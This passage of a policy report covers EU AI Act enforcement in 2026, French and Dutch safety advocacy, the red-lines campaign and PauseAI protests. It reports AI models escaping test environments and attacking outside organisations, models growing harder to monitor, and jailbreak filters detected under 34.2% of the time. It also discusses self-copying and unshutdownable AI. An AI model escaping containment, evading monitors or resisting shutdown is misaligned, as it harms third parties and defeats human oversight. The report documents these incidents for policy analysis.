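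Access is of little use without skilled staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026. That was about a third of the number the chairs had recommended for the safety unit a year earlier. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on others' models. The chairs had requested the whistleblower channel, among other things.

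### The first cases

The powers took effect just after incidents of the kind they were meant to address. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 31 July senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

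Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post". But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice went to the AI Office and nobody told the Parliament.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions concerned safety and security and others copyright, so catastrophic risk was only part of what the AI Office asked about. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for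 information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He noted that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission's language soon became sharper. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and reminded them that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

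In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the questioning at a summit in Dublin and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Beyond the two hacks, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem that safety researchers consider central to loss of control.

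Models that attack outsiders during a test are not under reliable direction. That seems enough to count as loss of control under the code, though not under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Both incidents occurred during testing, and the Act exempts some research and testing before release, so lawyers have questioned whether it applies at all. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The code strengthens that argument because both companies signed it, and its signatories accept that they should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so if a court found that the exemption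 covered these tests, the signatures would probably not be enough to support a fine.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for stronger action in an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They urged the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers as needed, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

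By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open one in December or possibly January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

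## French safety organisations and the campaign for red lines

The code of practice lets each company decide how much risk from its models is acceptable. Three French organisations want something stricter. SaferAI has worked out how a developer or regulator could set a numerical limit and keep to it. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) wants governments to agree on limits internationally, and Pause IA wants companies to stop training more powerful models. The French government resisted binding rules for such models in 2023.

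### Teaching, policy advice and public pressure

CeSIA says it was founded in March 2024, and it began with teaching. It created ML4Good, a ten-day course in technical AI safety that organisers in Europe and elsewhere have repeated more than ten times, partly with funding from the EU's Erasmus+ programme. It also teaches an accredited course at two leading French universities. Its main early research project, BELLS, tested the filters that companies use to catch attempts to get past their AI models' rules. Every filter failed on at least one set of attempts, detecting less than 34.2% of them. This is a problem for the code of practice, which allows a company to rely on filters to make a dangerous model acceptable.

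CeSIA also held round tables with Mistral AI, the OECD and French regulators, and helped draft the code. When its staff present AI risks, they generally use failures that researchers have already demonstrated rather than theoretical arguments, much as FLI relied on documented bias in 2022. To reach the wider public, CeSIA advised French YouTubers, one of whose videos reached three million views. It later commissioned an OpinionWay poll in which 8% of French respondents wanted to accelerate AI development and 42% wanted to pause or significantly slow it, according to CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. Because the 42% includes both those who wanted a pause and those who wanted a slowdown, it is unclear how many support a halt.

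Pause IA campaigns publicly for a halt. Its founder, Maxime Fournes, later led the international PauseAI movement, which demonstrated in Brussels in February 2026.

### SaferAI's method for limiting risk

American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found no comparable limit in AI companies' safety policies. These policies typically describe a dangerous ability and the safeguards it would trigger, but not how much harm the company is prepared to risk. Risk could therefore keep growing as models improve and safeguards fall behind, without the company breaking any limit it has set.

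SaferAI's procedure starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance combines the probability and severity of harm over a given period. If nobody can put a figure on the harm, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. For example, it could accept at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

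The developer must then turn the tolerance into quantities that engineers can measure. It writes out the steps that could lead to the harm and asks experts how likely each one is. It uses their answers to set pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually the model's score on a test of some ability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example how often users get past them.

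In a fictional example from the paper, a developer wants to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. If its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model to the third level of a published security scale. If it can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. If a developer has weak security and refuses to accept more risk, it must limit itself to a less capable model. Campos and colleagues expect this to be common, because few safeguards exist against the most serious dangers.

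The difficult step is to connect a test score with a sum of money, and Campos and colleagues admit that current methods struggle to do it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed a way to estimate the connection. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts first estimate these factors for a world without AI assistance, then estimate how they would change if a model reached a certain test score. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

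| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected damage per year | $8 million | $32 million |

Because the experts are uncertain, they give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then draws many random combinations from those ranges and counts how often the total exceeds a given amount. This count matters because a loss that averages $32 million can still have a small chance of being far larger, and the tolerance is meant to limit that chance.

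Murray and colleagues tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, where companies already record damage in money. They also designed it for loss of control, but it would need considerable adaptation. The model itself might start the chain of events, so there may be no attackers to count, and there is no history from which to estimate a normal rate. The result would depend almost entirely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely about loss of control. A precise figure could make their guesses look more reliable than they are. Still, people who dispute an estimate can see which step they disagree about, and can compare a prediction of ten times more damage with what happens, which they can't do with a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

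SaferAI also acknowledges that the thresholds should depend on how a company deploys a model, including how many copies run at once, as well as on what the model can do. It left deployment out for the time being to stay close to the policies companies already had.

SaferAI's ratings of company policies apply the same ideas. Campos and colleagues report that the 2024 ratings found no well-defined risk tolerances and no systematic search for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks companies on criteria that closely follow SaferAI's framework. One company scored 9% for setting a risk tolerance. It had thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these depended on whether the person causing the harm was a talented student or a malicious expert. The assessors wanted one limit for each kind of harm, whoever caused it.

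### Traces in the code and in European standards

The final code resembles SaferAI's framework in several respects. Its risk tiers work much like the framework's key risk indicators, each tier calls for certain safeguards, and a company that can't make the risk acceptable may not proceed. SaferAI published its framework in February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the code, so the drafters could have used it. But the resemblance does not prove influence, because some companies' own policies already linked capabilities to safeguards in this way.

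The code does not require SaferAI's most distinctive proposal, a limit on the probability and severity of harm that is separate from the model's abilities. Campos and colleagues thought that regulators should ultimately set this limit through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. The clearest influence was that of the code on SaferAI's work, since Murray and colleagues designed their later method to cover the four risks that the code specifies. CeSIA says the code incorporates its contributions too, but does not identify any clause that does so.

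SaferAI has a firmer position in the drafting of technical standards. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, co-leads work on the European standard for AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. This work takes place in JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. SaferAI's representatives also attended the committee's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 as part of national delegations, while trade unions and consumer groups had their own representatives, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

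Harmonised standards can have more legal weight than the code, but the committee's standards cover AI systems in high-risk uses and are separate from the code, as Hallensleben (2025) explained in a presentation that week. Gealy's standard would therefore help a recruitment firm manage the risks of its hiring tool, but it would not set a limit on pandemic risk for the developer of the underlying model.

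### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the change of name reflected French priorities. CeSIA used the preparations to argue for a national body to evaluate AI models and for red lines, meaning absolute limits on what AI may do. It published an opinion article on red lines with Yoshua Bengio's support, and helped organise a symposium where Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita spoke. CeSIA reported that all the panellists were interested in the idea.

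CeSIA got part of what it wanted before the summit opened, when France created INESIA, a national institute for assessing and securing AI. According to Campus France, the institute brings together existing agencies for cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation without forming a new legal entity. CeSIA had advised the government on such a body, but other countries already had AI safety institutes, so France might have created one anyway. CeSIA also counted 11 citations of its advice in the final report of the summit's expert consultation. On the summit's second day, it held an official side event with Sorbonne University on the role of AI safety institutes.

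This access had little effect on the summit's outcome. DW (2025) reported that dozens of countries signed a declaration calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the United States and Britain declined. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, found almost nothing on safety in the declaration's 799 words. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI.

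The Paris summit was also a deadline for 13 developers, which had promised at the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety policies by then. SaferAI dated its framework 10 February, the opening day, when companies and officials were likely to be discussing those policies. However, the promises were voluntary, and the companies would choose their own thresholds.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

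Seven months later, on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York, according to CeSIA (2025). CeSIA and The Future Society had organised the call. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that nations unable to agree on what they wanted from AI could at least agree on "what AI must never do", as quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

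The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples of forbidden uses include mass surveillance, giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and deceiving people into believing they are talking to a human. Its examples of forbidden behaviour include an AI system helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation, and being impossible to shut down once people lose control. The campaign does not endorse any particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

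EU law already contains red lines on uses of AI, and the organisers cite the AI Act's bans as a precedent. For dangerous behaviour, the Act and the code mostly require developers to assess and reduce risks, without forbidding any specific ability. An absolute ban on uncontrolled self-copying would therefore be new to EU law, whereas a ban on social scoring would mainly extend an existing EU rule to other countries.

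More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Many of the European politicians who signed had left office, including the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Others could still influence legislation, including Brando Benifei; Sergey Lagodinsky, who had followed the AI Act for the Greens in the European Parliament; Anna Ascani, a vice-president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies; and Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, members of Britain's House of Lords. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

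PauseAI also signed, although it wants more than the call demands. A pause would stop the most powerful training runs now, while a red line would stop a developer only when a model came close to a forbidden ability or use. The call attracted such varied supporters partly because it lists pandemics, disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations together. It warns that people may lose meaningful control of AI but does not mention extinction.

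### Can anyone verify a red line?

A prohibition has little effect if nobody can tell when a developer has broken it. Some of the organisers' examples would be much easier for an inspector to check than others.

| Prohibition | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Posing as a human | Whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI, which any user can test |
| Control over nuclear launches | How a state's most secret military systems work |
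| Self-copying without permission | Whether a model would copy itself, even when it does not expect a test |
| AI that people can't shut down | Whether operators could stop every copy, including stolen ones |

Self-copying shows the difficulty, because a test can prove that a model is able to copy itself, but good behaviour in a test does not prove that it never will. The wording is also a problem, because a company whose managers approved every step by which AI systems designed their successors would have "explicit human authorization" however fast the process became.

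The organisers reply that a treaty should include auditable checks and an independent body to oversee them. They suggest an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would write common auditing procedures and examine models from any country, while national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. They also point out that an international body has overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes.

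That precedent is more encouraging about political cooperation than about verification. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch its destruction, whereas a model's owner can hide a copy on a few disks. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification body and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret weapons programme.

Another answer is to put the burden of proof on developers, so that regulators don't have to prove a model is dangerous. Scientists from China and Western countries proposed this in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which calls on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. But Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a way to give strong safety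 assurances for large language models. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would have to stop the most capable models until such a method existed, which is close to what Pause IA wants. If they accepted weaker evidence, they would again be relying on imperfect tests.

A workable agreement would probably start with steps outsiders can observe, such as whether a developer tested a model, gave auditors access and rehearsed shutting it down. Checking these steps would leave much of the danger unmeasured, but inspectors could at least catch a company that skipped them.

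### From the call to the Paris Call, 2026

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and spoke to diplomats from more than 20 countries. Participants repeatedly raised the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, but in their account of Delhi they mention only a workshop.

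Support at the UN became more visible in September, when Volker Türk, its human rights chief, called on governments to agree on red lines and establish independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers, including the German chancellor and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release and proposed that states explore an international institution that could enable verification and convene governments when models crossed "capability thresholds".

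This comes close to the organisers' idea of an independent body, but the leaders did not propose any prohibitions or set a deadline. The campaign may have made the leaders more receptive to the idea, but they had a more immediate reason to act in the recent cases they cited of AI systems getting past safeguards and breaking into real systems.

France was not among the first signatories, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out. The next day, Macron told the General Assembly that countries needed to be able to audit AI models themselves, but also that France intended to compete in the race to build them. US President Donald Trump said that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His opposition is a serious obstacle because an agreement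 without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

On 24 September CeSIA and The Future Society narrowed their demands in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with AI Safety Connect. They urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until it could be done safely, and to turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that independent experts would verify. An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, met safety requirements. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. These demands address two weaknesses in the EU's rules, which do not clearly cover internal models and which let companies choose their evaluators. FLI and the Existential Risk Observatory also signed the statement.

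In November Macron held talks in Paris with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. He said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the resulting Paris Call, which included a promise of shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA objected that the document lacked means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA wanted governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of the year, but they had not done so by early December.

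## Dutch advocacy and the motions in the Dutch parliament

A national parliament can press its government to take a position in the Council of the EU, though it cannot amend the AI Act itself. The Netherlands is a likely place for people worried about catastrophe to apply such pressure. PauseAI began there, and the Existential Risk Observatory has been warning the public about human extinction for more than five years. Between 2023 and 2026, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, introduced a series of motions on AI. Most concerned the economy or Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and none of those about safety mentioned extinction or loss of control.

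### The Existential Risk Observatory

The observatory works mainly on public opinion. It believes that people know too little about existential risk, and that wider awareness makes regulation more likely. It has also made demands of governments, for instance by signing the September 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement.

When the observatory published its first study of media messages, one reader who shared its concern objected to measuring success by how many people had "a new nightmare". A member of the team replied that people have a right to know and can cope with the information. He said he had never met anyone who wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s.

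*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes that study, which Alexia Georgiadis carried out. She ran ten online surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger from AI.

Participants ranked the events that could cause human extinction in the next century. A message counted as effective if a participant added AI to the list or moved it up. On average 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

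These numbers probably overstate the lasting effect. Every participant saw a message about AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice. Participants who had just watched a warning could also guess which answers the researcher hoped for. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, the average estimate would settle at about 17%.

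The political answers matter more to a campaign that wants regulation. Participants who had become more aware of the risk widely supported a government role in regulating AI, while support for military involvement in developing it did not rise. That should reassure the Existential Risk Observatory, because alarm about a powerful technology could also make people want their own army to have it first. The observatory later repeated the exercise with more articles and videos, and also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

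### Awareness in the United States

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has also asked American adults to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question does not mention AI. The observatory counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". It published the figures in 2026 in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

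| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% |

With 300 respondents per survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, while the rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be. But the respondents were volunteers on a paid survey platform, who may follow technology news more closely than other Americans. The observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 34% figure very meaningful by itself.

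It suggests that awareness rose in 2026 because AI was improving faster and the media covered that summer's incidents so heavily. It does not mention its own campaign as a cause. The series also covers only Americans, so it cannot show whether years of outreach changed opinion in the Netherlands.

Even a large rise in awareness may not produce the laws the observatory wants. People who know about the risk often support strong measures, such as a government-mandated pause. But in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (December 2025), Otto still thought majority support was unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction rather than at a problem such as job losses. Dutch politicians have had similar priorities.

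### How a motion works

A Dutch motion gives a member's reasons and ends with a request to the government. Members table many motions in "two-minute debates", short plenary sessions that follow up a committee meeting. The Tweede Kamer's *Economische veiligheid en strategische autonomie* (2026) records one such debate, held on 30 June 2026. Each speaker read out one or more motions, and the chair numbered them. After a short break, the economic affairs minister, Herbert, gave the government's advice on all of them.

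A minister can leave a motion to the Chamber's judgement, which means the government has no objection. The minister can also advise against it, or call it premature and ask the sponsor to hold it back. A motion may change very little even when the government has no objection. Herbert, for example, did not object to a motion on investing in European "physical AI", which automates complicated manual work, but said the government was already doing this and had no extra money for it.

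The Chamber votes later, normally by party group, and the chair announces which groups were in favour. Members can ask for a roll call, as the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden (stemmingen)* (2026) records for two foreign-policy motions, but this is unusual. An advocate therefore gains little by persuading one member of a large party unless that member can persuade the rest of the group.

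An adopted motion puts political pressure on the government without binding it. In the June debate, one member thanked the minister for a letter about her work on his earlier motion on chip supplies. Another complained that Dutch dependence on American energy had grown even though the Chamber had adopted a motion on the subject. Sponsors sometimes include a reporting deadline in the text, which makes it harder for a minister to drop the matter.

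### Safety research and expert advice

The motion closest to the concerns of safety organisations dates from 28 March 2023, six days after FLI published its pause letter. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (26643, no. 986), asked the government to examine how to encourage new research on AI safety, for example through NWO, the Dutch research council.

Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of the liberal party D66, also used the term "AI alignment". She credited it to the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government, and explained it as bringing AI into line with human norms and values. This is broader than the usual meaning among safety researchers, and would cover a project on discriminatory software as well as one on whether a model resists being shut down. Her request was also modest, with no budget or deadline.

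The timing alone does not show that the pause letter prompted her motion. The motion does not mention the letter or a pause, and gives the rapid development of AI applications as its reason. ChatGPT had been public for four months by then, so a Dutch politician could have noticed that AI was moving quickly without the letter.

A week later the Chamber voted on three other AI motions from the same day (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023). One asked the government to talk to organisations about reducing AI's risks to society (no. 1002), and another asked for a comprehensive view of new AI products (no. 1003). Both passed with only one small group against. The third, which would have created an AI coordination centre as the WRR had recommended (no. 996), failed because the governing parties voted against it.

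In 2023, nearly the whole Chamber was willing to support talks about AI's risks, but not a new institution. The motion on talks could have given safety organisations access to the ministries, but it could equally have led to meetings with companies or rights organisations, since its title does not specify whom the government should consult.

Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) revived the idea of a new body on 29 September 2025 in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (26643, no. 1403). They argued that the government had a "blind spot" for AI and wanted it to set up a council of independent experts to give unsolicited advice on opportunities and risks.

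Such a council could be useful for a danger like loss of control, because a body that chooses its own subjects can warn a minister before the minister asks. However, the motion covers the adoption of AI as well as its development, so the council might spend most of its time on how hospitals and town halls use software. It would also be more limited than France's INESIA, because its only task would be to advise.

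### Attempts to loosen the AI Act

Other members wanted fewer rules. In May 2025, *Motie van de leden Martens-America en Vermeer* (21501-30, no. 645) asked the government to take the lead in securing an EU omnibus that would simplify digital law. The motion cited the warning in Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness that the AI Act could undermine AI development in the EU.

*Motie van het lid Valize* (Valize, 2025; 21501-33, no. 1146) went further on 2 September. It asked the government to press in Brussels for a temporary pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, with the duties enforceable only after the EU had provided clear technical and legal guidance. Valize, a member of the far-right PVV, cited a call by dozens of European technology companies to "stop the clock" for two years, and wanted the government to report back on its efforts before the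 Christmas recess.

This was the most important Dutch motion for catastrophic risk. A pause would have suspended the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply only a month earlier and were the main EU rules on the dangers that safety organisations fear.

The Chamber rejected the motion on 9 September. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025), only the VVD, BBB, JA21, FVD and PVV voted for it. All five parties are on the right.

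The result does not show that a majority shared the safety organisations' fears, because Valize had combined two sets of rules and a party that cared only about biased hiring software also had reason to vote no. Two months after the vote, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which eventually delayed some of the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

### European models and an extra summit

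By June 2026 the Chamber's main concern was access to the most advanced AI. The Tweede Kamer's *Europese top d.d. 18-19 juni 2026* (2026) records that Klos of D66 opened the debate ahead of that month's EU summit. On 16 June Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (21501-20, no. 2405), argued that unilateral decisions by other countries should not determine whether Europe can use AI. They asked the government to lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for developing frontier models, including computing power, research and talent.

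This motion is about sovereignty, and it conflicts with what some safety organisations want. PauseAI and Pause IA campaign to stop the training of more powerful models, while Klos and Dassen wanted Europe to train its own. The AI Office would find a European developer easier to supervise than an American one, but another competitor could add to the pressure on every company to release models quickly. The motion asks for no safety conditions in return for public support.

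Two weeks later, Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked for a summit on AI during the 30 June two-minute debate on economic security. He had not taken part in the earlier committee meeting and needed his colleagues' permission to speak. The government had already told the Chamber that it saw no need for an AI summit. In *Motie van het lid Dassen* (32852, no. 419), Dassen (2026) said this view misread what AI was doing to the economy and society.

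Herbert advised the Chamber to reject the motion. She thought AI was already high on the EU's agenda and being discussed in several forums, and saw no reason for an additional step. On 2 July Dassen (2026) asked less of the government in an amended version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (32852, no. 424).

| | No. 419, 30 June 2026 | No. 424, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government should do | Work towards an emergency summit of the EU's national leaders | Urge António Costa, who chairs their meetings, to hold an extra summit |
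| When | That summer | No date |
| Subject | Effects of AI on the economy and society | Only the effects of AI on the economy, security and society |
| Purpose | Discuss the effects and take action | None beyond the subject itself |

Under the second version, the government could comply by making the case for a summit to Costa, even if none followed. The new text also added *veiligheid* to the summit's subject. The word can mean safety or security, so leaders could have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks or military AI under that heading. Both versions state that AI is rapidly changing "our economy, security and job market", and neither mentions a catastrophe.

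The other two motions that Dassen tabled in the debate were economic. In one, he requested investment in physical AI (no. 418). In the other, he asked for an AI tax in the 2027 budget plans (no. 420), to soften the effect of job losses and perhaps pay for retraining. Herbert considered it unwise to slow AI down through taxes. In an amended version (32852, no. 425), Dassen asked only for a study of how such a tax could work.

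It is unclear whether the Chamber adopted the second summit motion. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, four months after Dassen tabled the motion, but the timing is weak evidence that he had any influence. The Dutch government had opposed the idea, and Herbert argued that the EU was already discussing AI in several places. A letter from the Dutch government to Costa, or a reference to the Dutch request in the preparations for Dublin, would be much better evidence.

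### Contact between advocates and sponsors

None of these motions names the Existential Risk Observatory, PauseAI or any other safety organisation. Only Valize's motion cites an outside campaign, which came from technology companies that wanted a delay. Dekker-Abdulaziz cites the WRR, an official adviser. Advocates may have suggested a phrase or briefed a sponsor, since politicians seldom list everyone who has spoken to them. But there is no sign of this in the texts, and members had many other sources of information about AI.

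The closest documented connection is through Dassen's party, Volt. Reinier van Lanschot, a Volt MEP, joined The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain in their November 2026 open letter on enforcing the AI Act. The letter shows that a Volt politician was working with safety organisations by then, but it appeared four months after Dassen's June summit motion and is not evidence that those organisations had a part in the motion.

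## PauseAI and street protest in Brussels

A politician can accept an expert's warning about catastrophic risk and still do nothing, because hardly any voters have asked about it. The protest movement PauseAI tries to organise voters who will ask, and leaves most of the briefing and drafting to groups such as ControlAI.

### A treaty to halt training

PauseAI wants a treaty that would ban training AI systems more powerful than the best existing ones until researchers can show that such systems would be safe. In February 2026 it called on the EU to start negotiating the treaty. It also wanted governments to monitor computing power, require safety evaluations and enforce red lines before any further scaling. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would decide when developers could continue.

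FLI's 2023 pause letter called for a halt of at least six months, which the laboratories could have arranged among themselves. PauseAI asks for more, a halt with no fixed end that would have to bind all the main countries, because if one stopped alone the others would carry on. The halt would end after "demonstrable progress in AI safety and alignment research", but PauseAI does not specify how much progress would be enough. Given the lack of strong safety assurances that Campos and colleagues noted, the halt could last for many years.

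PauseAI's leaders explained in mid-2026 why they don't rely on lobbying alone. They described a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it. To act on it, she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting and move before colleagues who would rather wait. Nobody has written to her about AI risk, so she goes back to the issues people do write to her about. If constituents had been writing to her about it for six months, she would find it much easier to act on the same briefing.

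PauseAI treats a protest as a signal of how many people care and how much. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that political leaders notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. It also wants trained organisers in place before a serious incident, because the chance to pass drastic measures afterwards might be brief. PauseAI keeps its protests peaceful and deliberately respectable, and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence.

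This reasoning applies better to the Parliament than to the institutions that would have to start treaty negotiations. The Council authorises them, usually on a recommendation from the Commission, and the Parliament votes only once there is a text. Voters can pressure the Council through their national governments, so PauseAI's national chapters matter at least as much as its events in Brussels.

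### The first Brussels protest, May 2023

On 23 May 2023, five PauseAI members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the company was hosting an event on AI. Volpicelli (2023) described the scene in a POLITICO article, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*. One placard read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable".

The organiser, Joep Meindertsma, was a 31-year-old Dutchman who had put his job as head of a software company on hold. A talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had first made him worry about AI, and the release of ChatGPT prompted him to act. His group was a month old and had about 140 members on the messaging platform Discord. He said most of them worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. The five protesters in Brussels included Ruben Dieleman of the Existential Risk Observatory and a robotics student who would not give his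 name.

Meindertsma had arranged to meet an official from a European commissioner's private office the same day, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned. Technology executives had easier access to politicians. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Brussels that week to meet legislators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was touring Europe and meeting national leaders.

The Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models three weeks later. The protest almost certainly did not affect them, because the rapporteurs had promised such rules in April. The protest's main result was the POLITICO article, which told the outlet's Brussels readers about the demand for a halt.

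### PauseCon Brussels, February 2026

PauseAI planned to return to Brussels in December 2025 with a training event called PauseCon, but moved it to 21 to 23 February 2026 because several speakers and participants could not come so close to Christmas. The new dates allowed it to secure Stuart Russell, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. About 80 people from 15 countries took part. Over the weekend they attended workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising, and made placards.

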